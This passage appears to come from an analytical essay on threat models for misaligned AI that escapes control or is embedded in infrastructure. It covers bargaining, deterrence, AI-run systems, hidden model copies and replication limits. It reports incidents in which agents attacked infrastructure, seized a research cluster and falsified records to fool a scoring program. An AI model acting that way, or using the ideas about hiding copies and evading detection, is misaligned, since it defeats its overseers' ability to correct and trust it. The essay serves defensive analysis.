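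People might be able to bargain with a single capable system. The Rogue Replication Timeline ends with a bargain in which an escaped AI faces a rival with more resources, recognises that a fight could destroy both sides, and accepts territory in space. For such a deal to hold, each side would need to be able to hurt the other and check that the other was keeping its promises. An AI that was becoming more capable would have a growing reason to break the agreement. People could also find it hard to make a credible promise, since a later government might delete the AI.

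Deterrence depends on knowing what the opponent values. Threatening to switch off one copy does little to deter an AI that has others. The agents of July 2026 were trying to pass a test, so they needed a way to give up on impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI has since begun training models to report broken tasks and stop.

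Developers can also change how a misaligned AI is disposed to act, which no government can do with enemy soldiers. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is probably the most encouraging difference between a misaligned AI and an army. However, the method works only while the developer controls how the model runs, and a full escape would end that control.

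### One capable system inside the infrastructure

The embedded AI is the harder case because people would depend on the same systems as the AI. Allied bombers could cut Germany's fuel supply without cutting their own, but a government that cut electricity to an AI in its grid would also cut it to hospitals and water pumps.

The AI might also be doing useful work. In the earlier model of a self-reliant city, suppose the damage rate is 0.05 and the AI's management of deliveries doubles the repair rate from 0.10 to 0.20. The city then functions at 75%. If officials switch off the delivery system but the AI keeps doing harm elsewhere, function falls to 50%. At least by this measure, partly removing the AI would be worse than leaving it alone, although removing it completely would be better than either.

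The closest precedent for a persistent misaligned AI may be the Sudanese government of the 1990s, rather than an enemy across a front line. Aid agencies there had to work through an authority that was causing much of the hunger. People living with an embedded AI might similarly have to repair a port that the AI helped to run, and judge whether each repair helped them more than it helped the AI. The comparison is weaker on outside pressure, because Sudan's rulers cared about recognition and money from abroad, while an AI might want nothing that foreign governments could offer or withhold.

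The 2026 incidents are weak evidence about this case. Agents gained full control of a cluster that OpenAI's research depended on, but staff could still stop the runs, and customers' services were unaffected. A system running a power company's billing, staffing and security would be much harder to stop that way.

### Stored copies and verified absence

After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model mainly responsible, but did not report deleting it. Keeping a copy is defensible, since researchers may need it to find out what went wrong, and two laboratories keep smallpox virus for similar reasons. But an inventory that would reveal a stolen vial would not reveal that someone had copied the model, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

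A file also gives no sign of its presence while nobody is running it, but smallpox could not persist for long without causing visible cases. In the earlier example, defenders had a 10% chance each month of noticing a hidden opponent. If those chances are independent, a year without detection cuts the probability that the opponent is still there from 50% to about 22%. If the opponent is an AI stored on a disconnected disk, there is nothing to notice, and the probability stays at 50% however long defenders wait.

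Even active agents can be easy to miss. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it did not find them until late July. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. METR had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96. The falsifications it saw were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. The investigators had the developer's cooperation and about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, whereas defenders might have few records or none after a full escape.

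It may be more practical to verify that a surviving copy could do little than to prove that every copy is gone. Large models need specialised computers, which are far easier to count than files. If controls on those computers kept R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, at 0.8, a weak agent that someone restarted would lead to five copies on average, including itself, before the line died out. Officials could then lift other restrictions without proof that no copies remained, much as a country with enough vaccinated people can tolerate an imported case of measles.

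That reassurance does not apply to the capable system, which might need only one copy in one well-equipped place and could wait until people relaxed the controls. To deal with it, officials would need evidence about particular machines, and would have to rebuild or replace any they could not trust.
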